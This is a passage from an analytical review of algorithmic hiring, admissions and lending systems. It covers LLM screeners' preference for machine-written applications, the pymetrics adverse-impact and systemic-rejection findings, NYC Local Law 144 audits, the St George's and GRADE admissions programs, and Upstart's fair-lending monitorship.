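To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues gave a screener ten summaries at a time, two versions for each of five people, and asked it to pick four. They did this 30 times for each of 24 occupations. The versions the screener had written were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. If those figures are ratios, these versions filled about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, compared with two for an unbiased screener. Elsewhere in the paper, "more likely" refers to a gap in percentage points. If it does here too, the imbalance was larger.

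The instructions were to identify the best candidates for "the role", with no role specified. A real screener would normally have the job description and the full résumé, so how well a short summary is written would probably matter less.

The researchers then tried two remedies. In the first, they told the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they added two much smaller models and took a majority vote.

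| Screener | Original gap (points) | Told to ignore authorship | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote reduces the measured bias, but it may do so mainly by adding noise. If the two small models voted at random, they would outvote the large one a quarter of the time. That alone would cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 41, but it would also halve the large model's advantage over chance in identifying the better candidate. The features in the regression explain almost none of the smallest model's choices, so its votes may have been close to random. Xu and colleagues report how much the bias fell, but not whether the panel still picked good summaries.

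### When every applicant uses a model

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, compared only machine-written cover letters. They matched each of ten job advertisements with 50 CVs from the same public collection that Xu and colleagues used. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, producing 5,500 letters. Nine of these models, which companies access through an online service, also acted as evaluators. The other two were small models that can run on a laptop.

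Each evaluator scored candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone and both together, repeating each score four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations. The researchers then compared the score each candidate received when using one model's letter with the evaluator's average score for that candidate across all eleven letters. The candidate's qualifications were the same throughout, so any difference came from the letter.

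When evaluators saw only the letter, they largely agreed on which models wrote best. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and those by GPT-4o-mini 0.44 above, while letters by Llama-3.1-8B, one of the laptop models, scored 0.53 below. When evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points and GPT-4o-mini fell slightly below average. The laptop models still scored lowest.

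The advantage shrank because evaluators got most of the information they needed from the CV. They agreed strongly on the ranking of candidates with or without the letter, but their agreement on which model had written the best letter fell from a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.27 when they also had the CV. For comparison, stronger candidates scored about 2.1 points higher than weaker ones when evaluators saw both documents.

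Self-preference was also small. With both documents, the largest increase any model gave its own letters was 0.22 points, by DeepSeek V4 Flash. This overstates the effect, because the nine evaluators gave that model's letters an extra 0.10 points on average. GPT-5-mini gave its own letters an extra 0.19 points, but the average evaluator also gave them an extra 0.12.

Measurable features of the text explain nearly all of the differences between writing models. When evaluators saw only the letter, they rewarded similarity to the job advertisement far more than any other feature, with readability second. Letters for weaker candidates tended to resemble the advertisement more than the CV, while letters for stronger candidates resembled the two about equally. An evaluator without the CV may therefore reward a candidate for repeating the employer's words.

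An employer that wants a neutral screener would need to test it on the kinds of documents it will screen. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the evaluator most affected by the choice of writing model when given only letters, and the least affected when also given CVs. Adding the CV made DeepSeek V3.2 more biased.

### How many candidates lose their place

Small differences in score can still matter near a cutoff. To measure this, Pagan and colleagues had each evaluator rank the 50 candidates for a job by CV alone. The researchers then gave the top 25 candidates letters written by one model and the bottom 25 letters written by another, and counted how many of the top 25 fell into the bottom half.

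Even when everyone used the same model, about two of the 25 people in the top half (8%) lost their places, because any letter reshuffles candidates with similar scores. In the worst pairing, where the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, a further 1.8 people (7.3%) lost their places. The choice of model accounts for nearly half of the roughly four places lost. With GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, the extra loss reached 3.2 places in some pairings.

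This is close to a worst case, since it assumes that every strong candidate has the worse tool and every weaker one has the better tool. In a real pool, both groups would use a mix of tools, so fewer strong candidates would lose out. "Strong" here means only the better-matched half of the candidates, who averaged 4.8 out of 10 on a scale where 4 to 6 means relevant background but too little specific experience.

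Pagan and colleagues argue that the harm falls on people who can't pay for better models. In their study, the small models are also the locally hosted ones, so the results can't show whether size or hosting causes the disadvantage. Many applicants can use a larger model through a free chatbot, so the group that depends on a model that runs on a laptop may be small.

### Why the estimates differ

A gap of 82 percentage points is compatible with an advantage of 0.22 points out of 10 because they measure different things. A screener that always scored its own text 0.1 points higher would pick it every time in a forced choice, a gap of 100 percentage points. Pagan and colleagues also report how often one model's letter outscored another's for the same candidate. The best writing model won 56% of these comparisons on average, a gap of only 12 percentage points.

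The larger difference between the studies is in what they compared. Xu and colleagues found their large gaps between machine and human writing, while Pagan and colleagues had no human-written letters. When comparing text from different models, both groups found weaker preferences that varied from model to model. The evidence that machine writing has a general advantage over human writing is therefore stronger than the evidence that applicants benefit from using the same model as the employer, though the evidence for the general advantage comes from short summaries read without the rest of the résumé.

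Studies outside hiring also disagree about how much of the measured self-preference is real. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier experiments and looked at questions that the judge had answered badly. When the judge's answer was replaced with another model's equally bad one, the judge often favoured that too. The paper estimates that difficulty in judging hard questions accounts for about 90% of the self-preference measured in those experiments. A similar control in hiring would compare another model's summary with a person's, but that comparison is missing.

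Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having models choose story elements from a fixed list. Judges that weren't told the source showed no overall self-preference once the researchers allowed for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between them. But labelling a selection as the judge's own, instead of another model's, raised its score by about 0.4 points out of 7, whether or not the label was true. By contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model judging medical answers ranked its own higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model wrote each answer made little difference. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family. If that carries over to hiring, an applicant could benefit from using a model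 in the same family as the employer's.

### Could a style reinforce itself?

Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated hiring rounds could entrench the favoured style, an effect they call "lock-in", but they did not test this. Lock-in would require a screener to reward a style, applicants to adopt it, and a new screener trained on the accepted applications to reward it at least as much.

The audits measured the first step in the laboratory. There is also good evidence that applicants use AI to write their applications. Cui and colleagues found that 64.6% of Freelancer.com workers with access to the site's AI writing tool used it at least once, and that it helped write 16.8% of all cover letters after its launch. But those workers were writing to human employers. Nobody has shown that applicants choose a model or style because an automated screener scores it higher, and most applicants don't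 know which screener an employer uses.

Applicants could have a strong incentive to adopt the favoured style. Suppose 1,000 equally able people apply for 400 interviews, and the style makes an applicant 60% more likely to get one, the top of the range Xu and colleagues found.

| Share using the style | Chance of an interview with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 38% |
| 50% | 49% | 31% |
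| 90% | 42% | 26% |
| 100% | 40% | – |

Each applicant gains by switching but slightly lowers everyone else's chances. Once everyone has switched, each has the same 40% chance as if the screener ignored style.

Training a model on past decisions can sustain or strengthen the loop, while training it on accurate outcome data can break it. When half of the applicants use the style, the employer interviews 246 who use it and 154 who don't. A model trained on those decisions would learn that the style predicts getting an interview. If it then ranked applicants by score, and nothing else separated them, it could give all 400 interviews to people who use the style. The two groups do equally well on the job, so a model trained on job performance would have no basis for rewarding the style.

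Some hiring systems learn from past decisions. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ConFit v3*, trained a model to rank résumés using a hiring company's records of whom employers accepted. They also trained it on rankings by Claude Sonnet 4.5, keeping only those that put the accepted résumé first. The model did better when they removed the cases in which it had struggled to move the accepted résumé up the list, about 7,400 of 11,700 training cases. The researchers explain that many of these cases included stronger-looking people who had probably never applied. But the same filter could also remove cases that could correct the model, where an employer chose someone whose résumé it undervalues.

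A language model's judgments can also enter the training data directly. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a ranking model for the job site Indeed on 200,000 pairs of jobs and candidates. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* reports that a language model labelled the pairs for which the company had no recorded outcome. In a live test, the system raised the rate at which employers kept the suggested candidates by 7%, and Indeed now uses it. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a similar method for job and people search. If the labelling model favours a style, the ranking model could learn that preference before any employer has made a decision.

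A screener that is never retrained could still pick up a style from examples in its instructions. *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026) proposed a system for Japanese graduate hiring that shows the screener a few previously evaluated résumés. One of its selection methods picks the résumés most similar to the whole collection. As more applicants used AI, that method would tend to pick more AI-written examples.

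These systems include the training step, but none of the studies tested whether it passes on a preference for a writing style. No one has retrained a screener on the applications it selected and measured whether the preference grew. Changes in the models could also interrupt the loop. GPT-4o-mini's letters scored higher than those of its successor, GPT-5-mini, when evaluators saw only the letter, but lower when they also saw the CV. An applicant who copied last year's favoured style could therefore find that a new screener no longer rewards it.

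## Audits of deployed hiring systems

Employers rarely let outsiders examine the systems that screen their applicants. One vendor, pymetrics, gave researchers its records, and since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain hiring tools to publish audits of them. Unlike the laboratory tests of language models, most of this evidence describes real applicants. It shows whom a system selected but not how those people later performed.

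### From games to recommendations

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, about half of which had annual revenues above $5 billion. The jobs ranged from warehouse work to financial analysis. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential company information but could not veto their findings.

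The system works as follows:

1. The employer chooses at least 50 current employees in the role. They play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism.
2. pymetrics trains a model to distinguish these employees' gameplay from that of random people in its database.
3. Applicants play 12 or 16 games, 12 of which are the same for every position.
4. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. In the study, a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation, and on average 58.2% of a position's applicants get one.
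5. The employer decides whom to interview. The average position received 2,404 applications, so Bommasani and colleagues assume that employers reject nearly everyone pymetrics doesn't recommend.

Step 2 uses random people rather than failed employees, so the model learns to identify people who resemble the current staff. These may not be the people who would do the job well.

pymetrics stores each applicant's game results and uses them again if the person applies for another of its positions within 330 days. This makes gaming harder, because applicants can't replay the games to try a different approach. It also means that someone who was distracted on the day has to live with the results for almost eleven months, at every employer that uses the vendor.

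### The impact ratio

US regulators compare groups' selection rates. Here, a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom pymetrics recommended. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation, though it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

A low ratio can arise by chance when few people apply. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also require the gap to be statistically significant, which they test with

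z = (s′ − s) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n + 1/n′)]

where s is the group's selection rate and n is its number of applicants, s′ and n′ are the same figures for the most selected group, and p̂ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. If a model recommends 30 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants, the ratio is 0.5 and z is 4.3, well above the limit. With 3 of 10 and 6 of 10, the ratio is the same but z is only 1.3.

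A position shows "adverse impact" against a group if it fails both tests. Because the researchers tested hundreds of positions, some gaps would look significant by chance, so they applied a standard correction (Benjamini–Hochberg) that aims to keep false positives to 5% of the significant results. Chance can still affect the results because the comparison group is whichever group did best in that position, and it may have done best partly by chance.

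### What pooling hides

Suppose a vendor screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of ten positions. Nine of its models treat the groups equally and one doesn't.

| Positions | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first nine | 55 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 1.00 |
| The tenth | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| All ten pooled | 525 of 1,000 | 555 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

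US guidelines apply to each job separately, and by that standard the tenth position has a serious disparity, even though an audit of the pooled figures would find nothing wrong.

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported only aggregate results, which showed no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled all the positions, but not when they tested each position separately.

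| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to the white rate | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The totals are below 1,746 because the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. Without the correction for multiple tests, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136.

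If every group applying for these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. Gender alone made little difference. Women faced adverse impact in 17 positions and men in one.

Black applicants sent a quarter of their applications to a tenth of the positions, partly because those positions drew more applicants overall. They had about 490 Black applicants each, compared with an average of roughly 200 across all positions. A gap of a given size is easier to detect when there are more applicants, so some smaller positions may have had equally low ratios that the test could not distinguish from chance.

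Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains the pooling problem with a different example, a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. The pymetrics results look more like the ten-position example, since very few positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Pooling probably hides adverse impact mostly because many positions with small gaps dilute a few with large ones.

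The summary also states that these tools "increase racial bias", but the study doesn't establish this because it has no data on whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. The nearest comparison is a 2022 study by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent fictitious applications to large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. But they measured discrimination differently and studied other employers.

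Missing data add further uncertainty. About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because some employers didn't let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out these applicants and many small positions, so they expect their totals to be too low. That is probably true of the number of people affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low, depending on how the people who stated their race differ from those who didn't.

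The study also applies a US standard to a worldwide applicant pool. Only 16% of applicants said they lived in the United States, although more than half gave no country. The most common city was London. US employment law may therefore not cover some of the positions with adverse impact.

### Rejected everywhere

When several employers use the same vendor, one set of game results can count against an applicant each time, though the applicant might expect separate judgements. Bommasani and colleagues define systemic rejection as being rejected from every position one applied for. Here a rejection means that pymetrics did not recommend the person.

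Some people would be rejected from every position they applied for even if the decisions were independent. To allow for that, the researchers calculate a baseline by multiplying the rejection rates of the positions a person applied for. If three positions have rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 30%, the baseline is 6%.

The observed rates were higher than the baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. As a rough comparison, if every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people would receive no recommendation after four applications, and about one in 6,000 after ten.

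The figure for ten applications is based on only 522 people, about 20 of whom were rejected everywhere. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people, about 3,600 of whom got no recommendation. But 84% of applicants used pymetrics for a single position, and the data don't show where else they applied.

In a few cases, the excess arises because different employers shared 42 of the models, and a shared model gives an applicant the same score each time. Very few people applied to two employers that used the same model, so most of the excess must come from separate models that respond to the same gameplay in similar ways, or from differences between the applicants themselves.

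The baseline ignores differences between applicants. Suppose that employers use unrelated tests, and that half of all applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at each employer while the other half have a 60% chance. The average rejection rate is 40%, so the baseline for four applications is 2.6%. The true rate of systemic rejection is 6.6%, because the weaker half are much more likely to be rejected by all four employers. A vendor's models could produce the same excess by correctly identifying weaker applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of applicant quality, and that this affects their finding on systemic rejection but not the one on adverse impact.

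Bommasani and colleagues argue that the pattern is distinctive to algorithmic hiring because they didn't find it in the data from Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies between October 2019 and April 2021. Some of those companies probably used algorithms, but not all from one vendor. Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as belonging to one person if they shared a first name, race, gender and several other details. The results were close to what they would be if the companies had decided independently. Among fictitious people with four applications, for example, the rate expected from independent decisions was 33.3% and the observed rate was 28.9%.

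This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline, Rose and Walters designed their résumés to be about equally appealing to each employer. The fictitious applicants therefore lacked most of the differences that cause some real people to fail repeatedly, and their rejections could look independent even if the employers would have agreed about real applicants. To isolate the effect of a shared vendor, researchers would need to follow the same real people through unrelated screening systems.

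In absolute terms, a fictitious applicant with four applications was almost three times as likely to hear nothing as a pymetrics applicant was to get no recommendation. Callbacks are rarer than recommendations, at about 24% compared with 58%, and a recommendation only gets a person's application in front of a recruiter.

### Twenty-five applications instead of ten

Bommasani and colleagues examined whether people could escape systemic rejection by applying more widely. Because a model always gives the same result for the same gameplay, pymetrics could calculate how other models would have judged each applicant. The company ran a random sample of applicants through 495 models, which produced results for 939 people. No one was rejected by every model, and the fewest recommendations anyone received was 52.

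Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also tried a more realistic version. For each applicant, they took the models that had assessed that person and added every model that shared at least one applicant with those. This raised the average number of models available per person from about one to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set.

People needed 25 applications for the rate of systemic rejection to fall below 0.1%. With independent decisions, 10 would have been enough. The figure of 25 is an average across the sample, and the people most at risk would need more. The person with 52 recommendations out of 495 would have about a 6% chance of getting none from 25 models drawn at random from the full set.

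The simulation shows what each model would have decided about people who never applied, but not whether those people would have done the job well. The study also has no data on which recommended applicants employers interviewed or hired.

### An audit of the code

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier audit of pymetrics, reached a more favourable conclusion. The auditors examined the company's source code in the summer of 2020, along with records of seven completed client projects. pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to Northeastern University, which received the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they didn't alter the methods or results.

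The audit checked how pymetrics tests a model before an employer uses it. The company keeps a reference group, typically of more than 10,000 players who have stated their race and gender, with equal numbers from each demographic group. It applies the new model to these players and calculates impact ratios at two cutoffs. If any ratio is below 0.8, its data scientists look for a fairer model, and if they can't find one that also predicts well enough, they don't release a model.

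Wilson and colleagues found that the code did what pymetrics said it did. The models didn't use race or gender as inputs. The auditors tried to get a biased model through by manipulating the employee data, but the process either removed the bias or flagged the model. A data scientist could still have released an untested model by hand. To prevent this, pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

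These findings are compatible with the later ones because the people who apply for a particular job are not the reference group. Suppose a model recommends 50% of white players and 45% of Black players in the reference group. The ratio is 0.9, so the model passes. If the white applicants for this job play more like its current staff than the white players in the reference group did, the model might recommend 60% of them and 45% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75.

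pymetrics said it also tested its models on real applicants after release, which could have caught such a case. Wilson and colleagues didn't audit that process. Nor did they examine whether the games predict job performance.

### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission an independent audit of certain hiring tools every year and publish the impact ratios by race and sex. The law sets no minimum ratio. Whether a tool is covered depends on how much weight the employer gives its output, so two employers could use the same tool and have different obligations. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered.

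In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may have put the report where the students couldn't find it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

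Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues, however, cite interviews in which auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the search began. Since a low ratio can be used against an employer in court, the published audits are probably a favourable sample, much as a lender's records cover only the people it expected to repay.

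In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger set of 116 audits published by November 2024, with less reassuring results. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier figure. The 13 distinct reports in the first study had about 30 ratios each, so the nine low ratios could have been spread across most of them.

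The audits may also pool data in the way that hid the disparities at pymetrics. An employer's published audit may use data from many companies and jobs, with little or none from its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers that used tools from HireVue, another vendor, probably because the reports drew on the same analysis. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an example in the city's guidance appears to merge all of a vendor's data. By that method, pymetrics would report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants.

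About one in six reports used test data instead of real applicants. Some auditors generated the scores with a random-number function, which would tend to produce similar rates for every group regardless of how the tool treated real people.

Missing demographic data could change many of the results. Suppose a tool selects 55 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.91. Another 20 applicants didn't state their race. If all 20 were Black, the ratio would be 0.76 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.06 if it had selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same racial and gender mix as the others, the share fell to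 28%.

The city has done little to improve the record. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective". The Comptroller also criticised its handling of complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate, according to the firm. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the review covered July 2023 to June 2025. DCI has an interest in the matter because it conducts many of the audits.

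### Training on current staff

The pymetrics system can create feedback because its models learn from an employer's current employees and influence who is hired. If the employer later commissions a new model for the same role, its training data may include employees the old model recommended.

Suppose cautious and bold players do a job equally well and apply in equal numbers, but 30 of the 50 employees in the training data are bold. A model that used only this feature would score bold players above the cutoff and cautious players below it, so the employer would hire only bold players. As they replaced people who left, the next set of 50 might include 40 bold players, and the next model would score the two groups even further apart.

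A real model uses dozens of features, so the narrowing would be less extreme. The fairness test would also limit it if bold players were more common in one racial group, since the model might then fail the test. But if playing style were unrelated to race or gender, the test would not detect the narrowing.

The employer's choice of which employees to train the system on also matters. Wilson and colleagues describe this group as high performers, whom the employer identified from its performance data. Such data can reflect how managers treat people, as with the French cashiers who worked more slowly under biased managers. Like any record of past hires, the data also omit anyone the employer wrongly turned away.

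In Smith's *Q&A* (2026) with the researchers, Bana suggests that workforces that lack diversity may partly explain the racial disparities. She also suspects that the games pick up behaviour linked to race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people inflate balloons, and someone who has lived in poverty may have good reason to be cautious. She stresses that the study has no causal evidence for either explanation. She advises employers to explore with a random subset of applicants, and to repeat this regularly because jobs change.

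None of these studies follows a model as it is repeatedly retrained. The pymetrics records cover four years and 555 models, but Bommasani and colleagues didn't link the people one model recommended to the employees whose data trained the next. They report one result for each position over the whole period, so their results don't show whether a disparity grew or shrank. Wilson and colleagues examined the process at one point in time.

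New York's annual audits come closest to a series over time. Gerchick and colleagues found reports for both 2023 and 2024 in 13 cases, but some of the later reports appeared to cover the same period as the earlier ones, and others added new data to old. Many gave no version number or other sign of whether the tool had changed. If a ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.82 between two such reports, the cause could be a retrained model, a different mix of applicants or a new employer in the pooled data.

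## Records from deployed admissions and lending systems

Outside hiring, investigators have examined a few selection systems in detail. The oldest is a program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London that chose which applicants to interview. It copied earlier selectors' decisions and did not use data on how students later performed. GRADE, which the University of Texas at Austin adopted three decades later, also learned from past decisions.

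### A program that copied its selectors

St George's received about 2,000 applications a year and interviewed about a quarter of the applicants. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes the program the school used for initial selection. Geoffrey Franglen, a doctor at the school, studied how staff graded application forms and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. The aim was to save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors. By 1982, the program did all the initial selection.

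The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It then lowered the chances of women and of people it classed as non-European. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered this in late 1986 when he saw an administrator using the program. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (Collier, 2020), he recalls asking the administrator to change only the applicant's sex and race. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection.

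Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race relations law. In February 1988 the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year, or 3% of the total, may have lost an interview because of their sex or race. If the number of interviews was fixed, 60 lost interviews would mean that about one interview in eight went to someone who would not otherwise have had it.

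A minister told Parliament that the school had accepted the findings and revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). Lowry and Macpherson add that the school offered places to three people it had previously rejected. But the administrator had raised the problem internally in 1984, and Collier writes that a manager told him to keep it confidential.

Changing only two entries on the screen isolated their effect on the program's output, but it doesn't show whether the program was harsher than the selectors it replaced. Lowry and Macpherson say that the program only reflected existing bias, but a high correlation between its results and the selectors' across all applicants could hide a difference in how they treated a minority of them. The school's intake doesn't answer the question either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5%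 at Westminster Medical School, but nobody knew the corresponding shares of applicants.

### GRADE at the University of Texas

In 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using a system called GRADE to help choose its PhD students. Applications had almost tripled since the early 1990s, and the old practice of giving every file at least two full reviews would have taken an estimated 700 hours. GRADE is a logistic regression trained on the department's past admissions decisions (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013). Its features include grades, test scores, letters of recommendation and the universities each applicant had attended. It predicts how likely the committee is to admit an applicant and converts that probability into a score from 0 to 5, the scale the reviewers used.

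A person still looked at every file, but could check it quickly if GRADE predicted a clear acceptance or rejection. The number of full reviews per applicant fell by 71%, and total reviewing time fell by at least 74%. These figures measure efficiency, not whether the department chose better students. GRADE also had no data on publications or awards. The department told reviewers to look for these, so an applicant with poor grades and excellent publications depended on a reviewer noticing the publications during a quick check.

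GRADE's university ratings could reinforce past rejections. They depended partly on how often the department had admitted each university's students, with a cautious starting assumption for unfamiliar universities. Suppose an unfamiliar university starts with the equivalent of one admission among ten past applicants, or 10%. Ten real rejections would lower the estimate to one in 20, or 5%, and ten more would lower it to one in 30, or 3.3%. If the department retrains the system on these decisions, each rejection lowers the chances of the next applicant from that university, even if the rejected students would have done well. GRADE also used faculty members' lists of "elite" and "good" universities, which rejections would not change.

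The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, according to Texas Standard, a public radio programme. A report in the AI Incident Database says the department announced this on Twitter that December, a day after the plasma physicist Yasmeen Musthafa criticised the system there. The department said it was committed to addressing the lack of diversity in its field. Critics told Inside Higher Ed that the department should never have used the system.

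If the department's dates are right, Musthafa's criticism prompted the announcement but not the decision. The withdrawal also doesn't prove that GRADE disadvantaged any group. To find out, the department would have to compare its decisions with those of reviewers who hadn't seen the scores.

### When the decision is the label

A record of past decisions has no missing labels, because the institution either accepted or rejected every applicant. But the labels include the selectors' mistakes. A university could instead train a model on students' exam results, which measure performance more directly but bring back the problem of selective labels.

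If an institution always follows its model's recommendations, the decisions recorded as labels are the model's own. After St George's automated its initial selection, refitting the program to recent decisions would have produced the same program, whatever its bias. Every model used this way is performatively stable, and its predictions of the decisions are always correct.

Reviewers can weaken the loop by disagreeing with the model. Suppose a committee used to take 10 points off women's scores, and a model learned to do the same. A new committee has no such bias, but its final scores weight the model at 90% and its own judgement at 10%. Women now lose 9 points, and the next model learns that penalty. After five rounds of retraining, the penalty is still 5.9 points. It would be 0.3 points if the committee and the model had equal weight, and would stay at 10 with full automation.

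The same arithmetic applies to errors unrelated to sex or race, such as underrating a university. Saving three-quarters of reviewers' time may therefore have a hidden drawback, because reviewers who read fewer files in full have fewer chances to correct the model.

### Changing schools to qualify

Texas shows how families respond to an admissions rule they fully understand. From 1998, the state guaranteed a place at any of its public universities to students who graduated in the top ten percent of their high school class. The goal was to improve access for disadvantaged and minority students. But a student's rank depends on their classmates, so students can improve their rank by moving to a less competitive school.

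In *Jockeying for Position*, Cullen, Long and Reback (2011) found that as many as 25% of students with both a reason and an opportunity to choose a school strategically enrolled in a different high school to improve their chances. These students tended to choose their neighbourhood school over a more competitive magnet school.

These moves displaced other students. If a neighbourhood school has 400 students in a graduating class, 40 qualify. If five strong students join the class, still only 40 qualify, so five students who would have qualified miss out. Cullen and colleagues found that the displaced students typically belonged to minorities, whatever the race of the students who moved. Overall, the moves slightly reduced the minority share of those who qualified.

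Changing schools for this reason is gaming, though the new school may also affect how much a student learns. The 25% figure doesn't apply to all Texas students. It is also a poor guide to how people would respond to a secret or complicated model, because families knew exactly what this rule rewarded and could plan years ahead. The rule stayed the same however students responded, so the study doesn't measure what happens when a system is retrained on people's responses to it.

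### Three years inside Upstart's model

The most detailed public examination of a working lending model followed a dispute about education data. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders such as Upstart might charge graduates of minority-serving colleges more. Upstart disputed the findings, but that December it made an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model.

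Before the monitor began testing, Upstart changed how it used education data. It began grouping colleges by their graduates' income instead of their students' average entrance-test scores. It also adjusted incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for those colleges, the model treated them as earning 10% more than the average for all colleges.

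Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found no evidence that any single variable acted mainly as a stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. The tests couldn't rule out that combinations of variables acted this way inside the model. The monitor also found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants in early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022. The 90% threshold is stricter than the 80% used in the four-fifths rule. The gap alone didn't prove that Upstart had broken the law, but it led the monitor to look for a model that would reduce the difference.

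The search produced two main candidates, Model 2 and Model 4. The monitor used Upstart's own measure of prediction error to compare them with the company's model.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

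Both models reduced the gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 would have brought every group the monitor tested to at least 90%. The monitor considered Model 4's extra error too large and would probably have recommended Model 2. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended that the company apply the same method to future versions.

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts repayment perfectly. If that model overestimates default among the people it rejects, lending to more of them will cost less than the table shows and could be profitable. The monitor found that the model overestimated default among borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, but it had no unscored loans like Monedo's to show how rejected applicants would have repaid.

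### How much accuracy a lender must give up

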